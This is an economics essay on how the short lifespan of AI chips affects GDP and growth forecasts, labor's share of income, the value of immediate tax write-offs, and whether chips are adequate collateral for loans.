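
| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% |

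Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so these probabilities aren't evidence that further jumps are likely. Even the moderate scenario, at about 0.8 percentage points a year, is more optimistic than the lowest of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In that lowest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to annual growth by 2030.

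### Why shorter lives raise the forecast

Wachter and Wachter equate a 25 percent depreciation rate with a four-year lifespan. The next table shows the jump, and the growth that follows from it, recalculated for other lifespans using the same conversion.

| Life | Depreciation rate | Capital before the boom | Productivity jump | Extra GDP, moderate | Extra GDP, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
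| 6 years | 17% | $930bn | 2.3 times | 5% | 42% |
| 4 years | 25% | $620bn | 2.7 times | 5% | 58% |
| 3 years | 33% | $465bn | 3.0 times | 6% | 72% |
| 2 years | 50% | $310bn | 3.4 times | 6% | 95% |

Shorter-lived chips have to earn more each year to justify the same spending. A dollar of AI capital must earn 32 cents a year if it lasts six years and 65 cents if it lasts two. This alone doesn't change J, because user cost for a given chip life is the same before and after the jump. But when chips wear out quickly, $155 billion a year supports only a small stock, so the later spending expands it by a larger proportion. AI capital must earn about $390 billion a year more than before the boom if it lasts six years, and about $480 billion more if it lasts two.

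Plausible errors in the depreciation rate don't change the inferred jump much. Market evidence that chips lose 25 to 40 percent of their value a year implies a jump of 2.7 to 3.1. Uncertainty about spending matters about as much. The $1,090 billion for 2027 is an estimate, since none of the five companies had published guidance for that year. If their 2027 spending only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the jump would be 2.4.

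Wachter and Wachter also test a depreciation rate of 15 percent, because about a third of an AI campus's cost goes on buildings and power equipment, which last much longer than chips. In their main version of this test, they keep the jump at 2.7, arguing that it is a real change in technology and shouldn't depend on accounting conventions. Extra GDP then rises to between 6.7 and 72 percent. When they instead recalculate the jump at the new rate, it falls to 2.2, which implies extra GDP of about 5, 15 and 39 percent in the three scenarios. The recalculated figures seem more consistent with their method. They inferred the jump from spending by assuming a depreciation rate, so a different rate should imply a different jump.

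### When investors are wrong

The method assumes that companies have correctly judged how productive AI is and how long its equipment will last. Suppose they expect chips to last six years and buy them until each dollar invested earns 32 cents a year. If the chips really lose 33 percent of their value a year, the return is about −2 percent instead of 15 percent. An economist who then put the three-year life into the formula would infer a larger jump in productivity, when the companies had actually overestimated how long the chips would last.

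Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the spending on fiber-optic cable in the 1990s. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. To test this, they calculate the productivity jump that each company's own spending would imply if it expected to be the only survivor. The results range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the spending implies large productivity gains even under this extreme assumption. Companies might also invest less than the technology justifies, because their managers are cautious or because they are protecting a monopoly.

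Revenue will eventually be a better test. Edward Conard's digest of economic research summarizes an estimate by Gildea and Azhar that if investment stays high, AI infrastructure would need $1.3 trillion of annual revenue in 2030, 7.4 times its current revenue. The largest cost is $555 billion of depreciation on computing equipment, assuming the equipment lasts five to six years.

### Subtracting the replacement bill

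Companies spend $441 billion a year just to maintain their AI capital by the end of the moderate scenario, $1,186 billion by the end of the transformative scenario, and $3,192 billion by the end of the singularity scenario. Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centers to add much less to net income than to gross income in the long run, because companies have to replace the equipment so often.

The next table subtracts these bills, excluding the $155 billion that companies were already spending on replacement. The model's parameters imply an initial GDP of about $24.1 trillion and an NDP of $19.4 trillion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

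| Scenario | Extra GDP | Extra replacement | Extra NDP | GDP growth | NDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1,304 | 286 | 1,018 | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Transformative | 4,756 | 1,031 | 3,725 | 19.7% | 19.2% |
| Singularity | 14,052 | 3,037 | 11,015 | 58.2% | 56.7% |

Replacement absorbs about 22 percent of the extra output, but NDP grows almost as fast as GDP because the rest of the economy also has a large replacement bill. In the model, depreciation as a share of a sector's output is approximately

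capital's share of income × d/(r + d),

where r is the required return. This is 21 percent for the AI sector and 19 percent for everything else. Other capital lasts longer, but producing a dollar of output takes more of it.

Depreciation comes out of capital's income, which the model sets at a third of output, so it can't be much more than a third of output however short-lived the chips are. That limit is probably too low for AI. A data center employs few people, so most of its revenue goes to the owners of its equipment. If capital received 80 percent of the AI sector's income, depreciation would be half of the sector's output, and what Carpinelli and colleagues expect would be closer to the truth.

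### Depreciation under full automation

If machines could do all the work, capital would receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey revised in 2025, examine economies in which capital can replace labor. In the simplest case, output eventually depends on capital alone:

Y = AK,

where A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If people save a share s of output and capital depreciates at rate d, the capital stock changes by

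sAK − dK

each year. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − d. With A constant, output grows at the same rate, so every percentage point of depreciation takes a full point off growth.

If sA is 0.30, the economy grows by 25 percent a year when the depreciation rate d is 0.05, and by 5 percent when d is 0.25. It doubles in less than three years in the first case and in about fourteen in the second. In most growth models, faster depreciation makes the economy poorer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, because each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Without these diminishing returns, replacing machines uses resources that would otherwise have made growth permanently faster.

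Switching from GDP to NDP doesn't help here, because NDP is (A − d)K, which grows at the same rate as GDP. A forecaster who assumes that capital lasts longer than it does will overestimate the growth of both by the same amount.

Trammell and Korinek include depreciation in their equation for capital but mostly leave it out of their results. For example, in an economy where machines reproduce themselves but making consumer goods still requires people, they give the growth rate of consumption as αsA, where α is capital's share in the consumer goods sector. Including depreciation makes it α(sA − d). If α is one third and sA is 0.30, consumption grows by 10 percent a year without depreciation but by only 1.7 percent when the depreciation rate d is 0.25. The omission is reasonable in a survey of whether growth could accelerate at all, but it matters when putting numbers into the formulas.

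Some qualifications apply to the one-for-one rule:

- A fully automated economy also needs power stations, factories and roads. If 30 percent of its capital depreciated by 30 percent a year and the rest by 7 percent, the average would be 14 percent.
- People may change how much they save. In the standard model of saving, growth is (A − d − ρ)/η, where ρ measures impatience and η measures reluctance to let consumption vary over time. Depreciation reduces growth one for one if η is 1, but only by half as much if η is 2.
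- Land and other natural resources may limit growth. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which these receive 5 percent of income. Long-run growth is then 20 times the rate of technical progress, whatever the depreciation rate.

Even with limited land, short-lived capital can delay growth by decades. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy eventually grows by 20 percent a year whether the depreciation rate, d, is 0.05 or 0.25. But with the same saving rate, the economy with faster depreciation reaches any given size about 56 years later.

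Depreciation also reduces growth when automation is only partial. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), if other capital doesn't change, an additional dollar of AI capital raises the growth rate of the total capital stock only when its output, minus what people consume of it, exceeds the sum of its depreciation rate and the current growth rate. At 25 percent depreciation and 3 percent growth, that threshold is 28 cents a year. Capital that produces 40 cents a year therefore raises growth only if people consume less than 12 cents of it.

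### How cheaper chips offset depreciation

The calculations so far assume that the same spending always buys the same amount of capital, but it buys more when chips get cheaper. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, a Federal Reserve note (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026), classifies the AI buildout as an investment-specific technology shock, an improvement that makes new equipment cheaper or better but does nothing for equipment already in place. Companies benefit only if they keep buying new equipment. A neutral technology shock, by contrast, raises productivity without lowering the price of equipment.

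Suppose one unit of output buys q units of capital in the Y = AK economy, with q starting at 1. Growth is then sAq − d. In the table, sA stays at 0.30 and d stays at 0.25.

| Years from now | Chip prices fall 20% a year | Constant prices | Chip prices rise 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 33.6% | 5.0% | 0.9% |

With prices falling by 20 percent a year, growth exceeds 25 percent within three years, even though the chips still depreciate quickly. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that additional computing stays equally useful. If doubling computing less than doubled output, falling prices would offset less of the depreciation.

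This equation measures capital in efficiency units, so d must exclude revaluation, the value chips lose because new ones get cheaper. If chips lose 30 percent of their market value a year while new ones become 20 percent cheaper, d is 12.5 percent and initial growth is 17.5 percent. Setting d to the full 30 percent would give zero growth.

Fiori and colleagues studied US data from 1993 to 2019 and found that investment rises by about 2 percent in the first year after a typical investment-specific shock. Output rises gradually, by around half a percent, as companies put the new equipment to use. These gains can outlast individual machines if replacements remain cheap.

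It is less clear that AI hardware is still getting cheaper. Fiori and colleagues say its price is falling relative to consumer goods, but they also report that prices of imported computers and semiconductors have started to rise after decades of decline. About 90 percent of US high-technology equipment is imported, and import prices tended to rise after earlier shocks of this kind. If the import price indexes miss much of the improvement in new chips, the price of a given amount of computing may still be falling. If the indexes are accurate, the right-hand column of the table is closer to the present situation.

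### Computing capital in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation model of how AI investment affects the world economy. AI gradually takes over more tasks, and growth comes to resemble the Y = AK case. The model tracks the stock of computing hardware, Q, using

yearly change in Q = IH − dQ,

where I is investment in new hardware after allowing for the extra cost of expanding quickly, and H is the computing capacity that a dollar buys. The paper sets d at about 30 percent, citing both hardware failures and obsolescence.

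A 30 percent rate seems too high for this equation. GATE measures Q in calculations per year and already counts improvements in new hardware through H. Subtracting obsolescence from Q as well, except for old chips that owners switch off, repeats the mistake BEA once made with PCs. Physical failures can't justify 30 percent either, since the operators of the Delta cluster replaced fewer than 1 percent of their chips a year.

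How much the chips' short life matters depends on growth. If purchases and the stock of chips both grow at rate g, and the stock depreciates at rate d, the stock equals 1/(g + d) years of current purchases. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months, a continuous growth rate of 0.83 per year.

| Growth of the stock | Years of purchases at d = 0.30 | Years of purchases at d = 0.15 | Difference |
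|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every ten months | 0.88 | 1.02 | 15% |
| No growth | 3.3 | 6.7 | 100% |

During a boom, halving the depreciation rate increases the computing stock by only 15 percent. Once growth stops, halving the rate doubles the stock that the same purchases can support. The rate therefore has little effect on when the model's AI systems first reach a given capability, but a large effect on how much of the world's output is needed to keep them running. In GATE, each additional chip, including replacements, is also more expensive when companies buy faster, so higher depreciation raises costs more than proportionally.

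Software improvements counteract depreciation because they apply to every chip already installed. GATE multiplies computing capacity by software efficiency to get "effective compute". The studies it cites find that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a group of chips bought today would have 1.2 to 1.8 times as much effective compute a year later, even after losing 30 percent of its capacity. These gains can't continue forever, and GATE slows software progress as efficiency approaches a maximum. After that, depreciation would outweigh the gains from software.

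GATE applies no depreciation to the capability gained from training. Computing used to train AI adds permanently to the size of the largest training run, which determines what AI can do. Zhang and colleagues find that AI model versions lose nearly all their market share within a year, but this is compatible with GATE's assumption because an obsolete version can still do everything it did before.

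### Growth thresholds for transformative AI

Some definitions of transformative AI require gross world product to grow at a minimum rate, commonly about 30 percent a year, or roughly ten times the recent rate. Trammell and Korinek instead call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital can drive growth on its own. The 2023 version of their survey used a broader definition, under which AI is transformative if it breaks the long-run stability of growth or of labor's share of income. None of the Wachters' scenarios comes close to 30 percent growth, and even "singularity" adds an average of only 8.3 percentage points a year.

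The world as a whole has no imports to subtract, so a chip counts in full toward gross world product when somebody makes it. Net world product subtracts depreciation, but it grows more slowly than gross product only while depreciation's share of output is rising. If that share rose from 16 to 30 percent over six years, net growth would be about 3 percentage points a year lower than gross growth. If growth were also accelerating by 6 points a year, net growth would cross a growth threshold only about six months after gross growth did.

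Growth in net product can reach 30 percent before growth in gross product does. Suppose the fully automated economy saves half of its output, starts with sA at 0.30, and can buy 10 percent more capital per unit of output each year. With d at 0.25, gross growth reaches 30 percent after 6.4 years. By then, cheaper replacements have reduced depreciation from 42 to 23 percent of output. Net product, measured in units of consumption, therefore grows faster than gross product, and its growth reaches 30 percent about seven months earlier.

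The life of capital affects the date much more than the choice between gross and net growth does. If d were 0.05 instead of 0.25 in the same example, gross growth would reach 30 percent after only 1.6 years. A net threshold wouldn't exclude a short investment boom, because chips added to the stock count as net investment until they lose their value. Requiring fast growth to continue for longer than the chips last would be a stricter test. Consumption, which GATE reports alongside gross world product, is another check because it excludes spending on replacements.

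## Tax, credit and labor-share decisions that depend on depreciation

Labor's share of income is almost the same whether chips last three years or six. But the chips' lifespan changes the value of a tax break for buying them by a factor of about two, and it can determine whether a lender's collateral covers its loan. As before, a three-year life means a chip loses 55 percent of its remaining value each year, and a six-year life means it loses 27.5 percent.

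### Labor's share of gross and net income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

Gross domestic income includes depreciation, which is income to nobody. If x is depreciation as a share of gross income, then

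labor's net share = labor's gross share / (1 − x).

The table applies this to BEA's accounts. The figures for 1970 and 2000 are rounded, and depreciation for 2026 is an estimate made by adding the recent rise in business depreciation to the 2025 share.

| Period | Pay as share of gross income | Depreciation as share of gross income | Pay as share of net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 58% | 13% | 67% |
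| 2000 | 56.5% | 14.5% | 66% |
| 2026 Q3 | 49.6% | 16.7% | 59.5% |

Rising depreciation explains about a fifth of the fall in pay's share of gross income since 2000 (1.3 of 6.9 points) and about a quarter of the fall since 1970. If depreciation had stayed at its 2000 share of gross income, and labor's share of net income had fallen as it did, pay would still be above half of gross income, at 50.9 percent.

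These figures leave out the earnings of the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes an estimate of those earnings in its measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses. On that measure, labor's share fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Even if depreciation had risen from 12 to 15 percent of business output, that increase would explain only about 2 points of the 11-point decline.

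The assumed life of chips matters far less. Under the earlier estimate of US hardware spending, depreciation in 2026 is $69 billion higher with a three-year life than with a six-year life, or 0.2 percent of GDP. The shorter life would raise labor's net share from 59.5 to 59.7 percent.

### What economists found before the AI boom

In the 2010s, economists debated whether to measure labor's and capital's shares of income before or after subtracting depreciation (gross or net). Benjamin Bridgman, an economist at BEA, found in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?* that the US labor share fell less after subtracting depreciation and taxes on production, and that the net share was still within its historical range. Matthew Rognlie argued in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) that net shares are the right measure for studying distribution. He found that housing accounted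 for all of the long-run rise in capital's net share since 1948.

In *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labor's share of income had fallen in most countries since the 1970s, whether measured before or after subtracting depreciation. They also showed that these gross and net shares can move in opposite directions, depending on what causes the change.

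Their reasoning starts from d/(r + d), the share of capital's earnings that only replaces lost value, where r is the required return and d is the depreciation rate. The next table applies this formula to hypothetical gross shares. Its last row extends their argument to shorter-lived capital. All figures are percentages.

| Case | r | d | Labor's gross share | Depreciation | Labor's net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
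| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 75 |
| Cheaper capital, used more widely | 10 | 10 | 56 | 22 | 72 |
| Lower required return | 6 | 10 | 59 | 26 | 79 |
| Shorter-lived capital | 10 | 20 | 59 | 27 | 81 |

When capital gets cheaper and companies use more of it, labor's share of income falls, whether income is measured before depreciation (gross) or after it (net). When the required return falls or capital wears out faster, labor's gross share can fall while its net share rises. AI could make capital cheaper by lowering the price of computing, and could also make it wear out faster on average by shifting investment toward short-lived chips.

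The latest figures look more like the second row than the fourth. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that earnings grew 23 percent in the year to the third quarter, while GDP grew 6 percent in current dollars. This implies that earnings' share of GDP rose by about 1.8 percentage points in a year, compared with roughly 0.2 points for business depreciation. The recent fall in labor's share is therefore mostly a shift toward profits. It is unclear how much of that shift AI caused, because in 2022 labor's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to research by Karabarbounis quoted in Jayakumar's *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (2026).

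### Taxing AI or sharing its gains

The 50.4 percent of gross income that doesn't go to employees overstates how much a government could tax or share. A third of it is depreciation. The rest is about 34 percent of gross income, or $11 trillion a year, and much of that isn't profit either. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* points out that it includes the rent homeowners are assumed to pay themselves, and business payments such as donations and deposit insurance premiums. Rental income grew by 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 percent.

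Corporate earnings are $4.42 trillion a year, and only part of that comes from AI. The same caution applies to AI GDP, which is also a gross measure.

How long chips last matters much more if a government taxes AI's gross earnings, for example through a levy on computing power or tokens. Suppose investors require an 8 percent return, equipment earns exactly its user cost, and the tax is 10 percent of gross earnings.

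| Asset | Gross earnings per $100 of equipment | Tax | Tax as share of the $8 return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, three-year life | $63.00 | $6.30 | 79% |
| Chip, six-year life | $35.50 | $3.55 | 44% |
| Office building | $11.00 | $1.10 | 14% |

A 10 percent tax on net earnings would take 80 cents in all three cases. A gross tax falls hardest on the shortest-lived equipment, though owners would probably pass much of it on to customers. Its advantage is that a tax office can count computing hours more easily than it can check how fast chips lose value.

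The net labor share is the right measure for deciding how much income a country can redistribute. The gross share is still useful for studying how companies divide production between workers and machines, because a company that replaces an employee with a chip also has to pay for the chip's depreciation. Karabarbounis and Neiman argue that even for inequality, the better measure depends on what is changing the economy.

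### Deducting a server's full cost at once

The tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025 made full "bonus" depreciation permanent, which lets companies deduct the whole cost of most equipment in the year they start using it. The equipment must be acquired after January 19, 2025, and have a normal tax life of 20 years or less. Servers and most power equipment qualify. An ordinary data-center building doesn't, so its owner deducts the cost over 39 years.

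A company gets the same total deduction whether it deducts the cost of equipment immediately or over time, so the benefit of an immediate deduction comes from getting it sooner. At the corporate tax rate of 21 percent, deducting $100,000 saves $21,000 in tax. The table compares an immediate deduction with deductions that match the equipment's actual loss of value. It discounts later deductions at 8 percent a year and, like BEA, applies half the depreciation rate in the year of purchase.

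| $100,000 of equipment | Yearly depreciation | Present value of deductions that match depreciation | Tax saved by deducting everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, three-year life | 55% | $90,800 | $1,900 |
| Server, six-year life | 27.5% | $80,600 | $4,100 |
| Power transmission equipment | 5% | $40,000 | $12,600 |

The subsidy is smaller for short-lived equipment because the company would have received most of the deductions soon anyway. A server that lasts six years gets about twice the subsidy of one that lasts three, and transmission equipment gets three times as much as the six-year server. Data-center owners therefore get a larger subsidy per dollar spent on power equipment than on chips.

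But a company has to replace short-lived chips more often to keep the same amount of computing, and it gets the subsidy each time. To leave investors with 8 percent after tax, equipment normally has to earn 10.1 percent on top of its depreciation. Immediate deduction removes the tax on that required return, so 8 percent is enough. This saves about 2.1 cents a year for each dollar of equipment in use, however long the equipment lasts. The saving reduces user cost by 3 percent for three-year chips, 6 percent for six-year chips and 14 percent for transmission equipment.

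The comparison with actual loss of value shows how far the law departs from taxing true income. It doesn't show how much companies gained compared with the ordinary tax schedule, which spreads a computer's cost over six calendar years:

- 20 percent in the first year
- 32 percent in the second
- 19.2 percent in the third
- 11.52 percent in each of the fourth and fifth
- 5.76 percent in the sixth

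These deductions have a present value of $87,600, so immediate deduction is worth about $2,600 more. That gain doesn't depend on how long the server lasts. The ordinary schedule deducts the cost faster than a six-year server loses value, but slightly more slowly than a three-year server does.

### What the write-off costs the government

During a boom, companies deduct much more than their chips lose in value. If all of the estimated $300 billion of US hardware spending in 2026 qualifies and its owners have enough profit to use the deductions, they will deduct $126 billion more than depreciation if the hardware lasts three years, and $195 billion more if it lasts six. That postpones $26 billion or $41 billion of tax. If spending stayed at $300 billion a year, the postponed tax would fall to $5 billion or $21 billion in 2028. A budget forecast based on the boom years would therefore overstate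 the permanent cost, especially if chips are short-lived.

Borrowing adds to the subsidy because companies can also deduct interest. The 2025 law limits most interest deductions to 30 percent of earnings before depreciation, which favors short-lived equipment. If $100,000 of chips earns its user cost, the limit is $18,900 a year with a three-year life and $10,650 with a six-year life. A limit based on earnings after depreciation would be $2,400 in both cases.

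For a tax on income, net earnings are the right base. Paul Samuelson showed in 1964 that if deductions match an asset's loss of value, the asset is worth the same to every owner, whatever their tax rate. Supporters of cash-flow taxes disagree. Robert Hall and Alvin Rabushka's flat tax, proposed in the 1980s, would let businesses deduct all investment immediately so that the tax wouldn't discourage investment. The tax office also wouldn't have to decide how long a chip lasts. But immediate deduction should come without a deduction for interest, as Hall and Rabushka proposed, because a company that gets both can end up with a subsidy on equipment it buys with borrowed money.

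### Warnings from the IMF and the BIS

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their investment with their own cash, but they are borrowing more. In its April 2026 stability report, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected $3.4 trillion of AI-related investment through 2029 and estimated that the largest cloud companies had raised more than $100 billion from bonds since January 2025.

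The IMF warned that these companies' fixed assets have an implied useful life of about seven years, while advanced chips could become obsolete within two. It calculated what would happen if the life were three years:

- Operating profit would fall by more than 9 percent of revenue.
- Debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion, if the companies borrowed to maintain their productive assets.
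- The cost of insuring their debt against default would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, from a current range of 0.2 to 1.6 points.

This probably exaggerates the danger, because the seven-year average includes buildings. If half of the assets are servers and the rest last 20 years, a seven-year average implies that servers last about four years. With fixed assets at 46 percent of revenue, shortening only the servers' life to three years would reduce operating profit by about 2 percent of revenue. The IMF itself called obsolescence a business risk, not an imminent threat to financial stability.

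The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is more concerned about weak demand and hidden debts. Its *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the June annual report, describes chipmakers and cloud companies buying stakes in AI companies, which then commit to buying chips or computing power. It also warns that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. Developers increasingly build data centers and lease them to cloud companies on long contracts with exit clauses, so a lender's income may be less secure than the length of the lease suggests.

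*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, also from the BIS, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but mostly stay off the cloud companies' balance sheets. If a project fails, the loss can still fall on a company that gave a guarantee.

### A loan that outlasts its chips

Lenders have accepted chips as collateral since at least August 2023, when CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against H100s, according to *The Fab visualizations*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital* describes a later plan to borrow about $12 billion through a separate company that would buy Nvidia's chips and lease them to xAI.

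*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares loans secured by chips with aircraft leasing. An airliner keeps much of its value for many years, so a lender can take it back and lease it to another airline. Chips have shorter economic lives, and their resale value is harder to predict.

The terms of existing loans show how lending to AI companies could go wrong. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) reports that private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, had more than $200 billion in loans to AI-related companies. The average loan lasts 4.7 years and has an interest rate 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark. Only 46 percent of the loans have collateral.

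Suppose a lender advances $75 million for five years at 10 percent interest, secured by $100 million of new chips, and the borrower repays $15 million of principal each year. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| Years after the loan | Still owed | Value of chips, six-year life | Value of chips, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 73 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 53 | 20 |
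| 3 | 30 | 38 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 28 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 2 |

With a six-year life, the chips are always worth more than the debt, but with a three-year life, they are worth less than the debt from the end of the first year until the borrower has repaid everything. The market evidence is closer to the six-year case, but if chips lost 40 percent of their value a year, the top of the likely range, they would be worth $9 million less than the debt after two years.

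The repayment schedule matters as much as the chips' life. If the borrower paid only interest and owed the full $75 million at the end, the chips would be worth less than the loan within a year, even if they lasted six years. After five years they would be worth $20 million.

A lender valuing chips as collateral should use the whole fall in their market price, including revaluation, because it bears all of that loss when it sells a repossessed chip. A depreciation rate that is right for net domestic product (NDP), which excludes revaluation, can therefore be too low for a loan.

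### The lenders' reply

Lenders expect customers' payments to cover the debt, and would sell the chips only if those payments stopped. In the example, $100 million buys about 2,500 H100s at $40,000 each, including servers and networking. The borrower's annual debt payment falls from $22.5 million in the first year to $16.5 million in the fifth.

| Rent per hour, at 70 percent use | Yearly earnings after running costs | Enough to pay the lender? |
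|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | $30 million | Yes, every year |
| $1.70 | $20 million | Not in the first two years |
| $1.00 | $9 million | No |

A five-year contract at $2.35 an hour would repay the loan even if the chips were worthless at the end. At recent rents, payback periods are about three years, which also leaves some margin. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* cites a Goldman Sachs finding that rents for older chips imply lives of five to six years.

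The contract protects the lender only if the customer keeps paying. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the large cloud companies have strong credit ratings, but AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public rating. A customer is most likely to default when computing has become cheap or demand has fallen, which is when the chips are worth least. If the customer stopped paying after two years and the rent fell to $1, the lender would be owed $45 million and hold chips earning $9 million a year.

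Some lenders protect themselves with a guarantee. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana has $27 billion of debt that matures in 2049, but Meta has agreed to a series of four-year leases and can leave at the end of each one. If it leaves and the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that lenders then depend on Meta's ability to pay. He also finds that outside debt mostly pays for buildings and power equipment, while cloud companies largely buy the chips with their own money. Long loans therefore finance short-lived chips less often than one might expect from total borrowing.

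Lenders often judge whether a borrower can make its payments during a contract by its gross earnings, before depreciation, and this is the right figure for that purpose. Net earnings, after depreciation, show whether the borrower can replace its chips without taking on more debt. At a rent of $2.35, the company in the example earns $30 million before depreciation. If it spreads the chips' cost evenly over six years, it has $13 million left to cover $7.5 million of interest in the first year. If it spreads the cost over three years, it loses $3 million before interest. The lender could still be repaid in full, but the borrower would need new money to stay in business.
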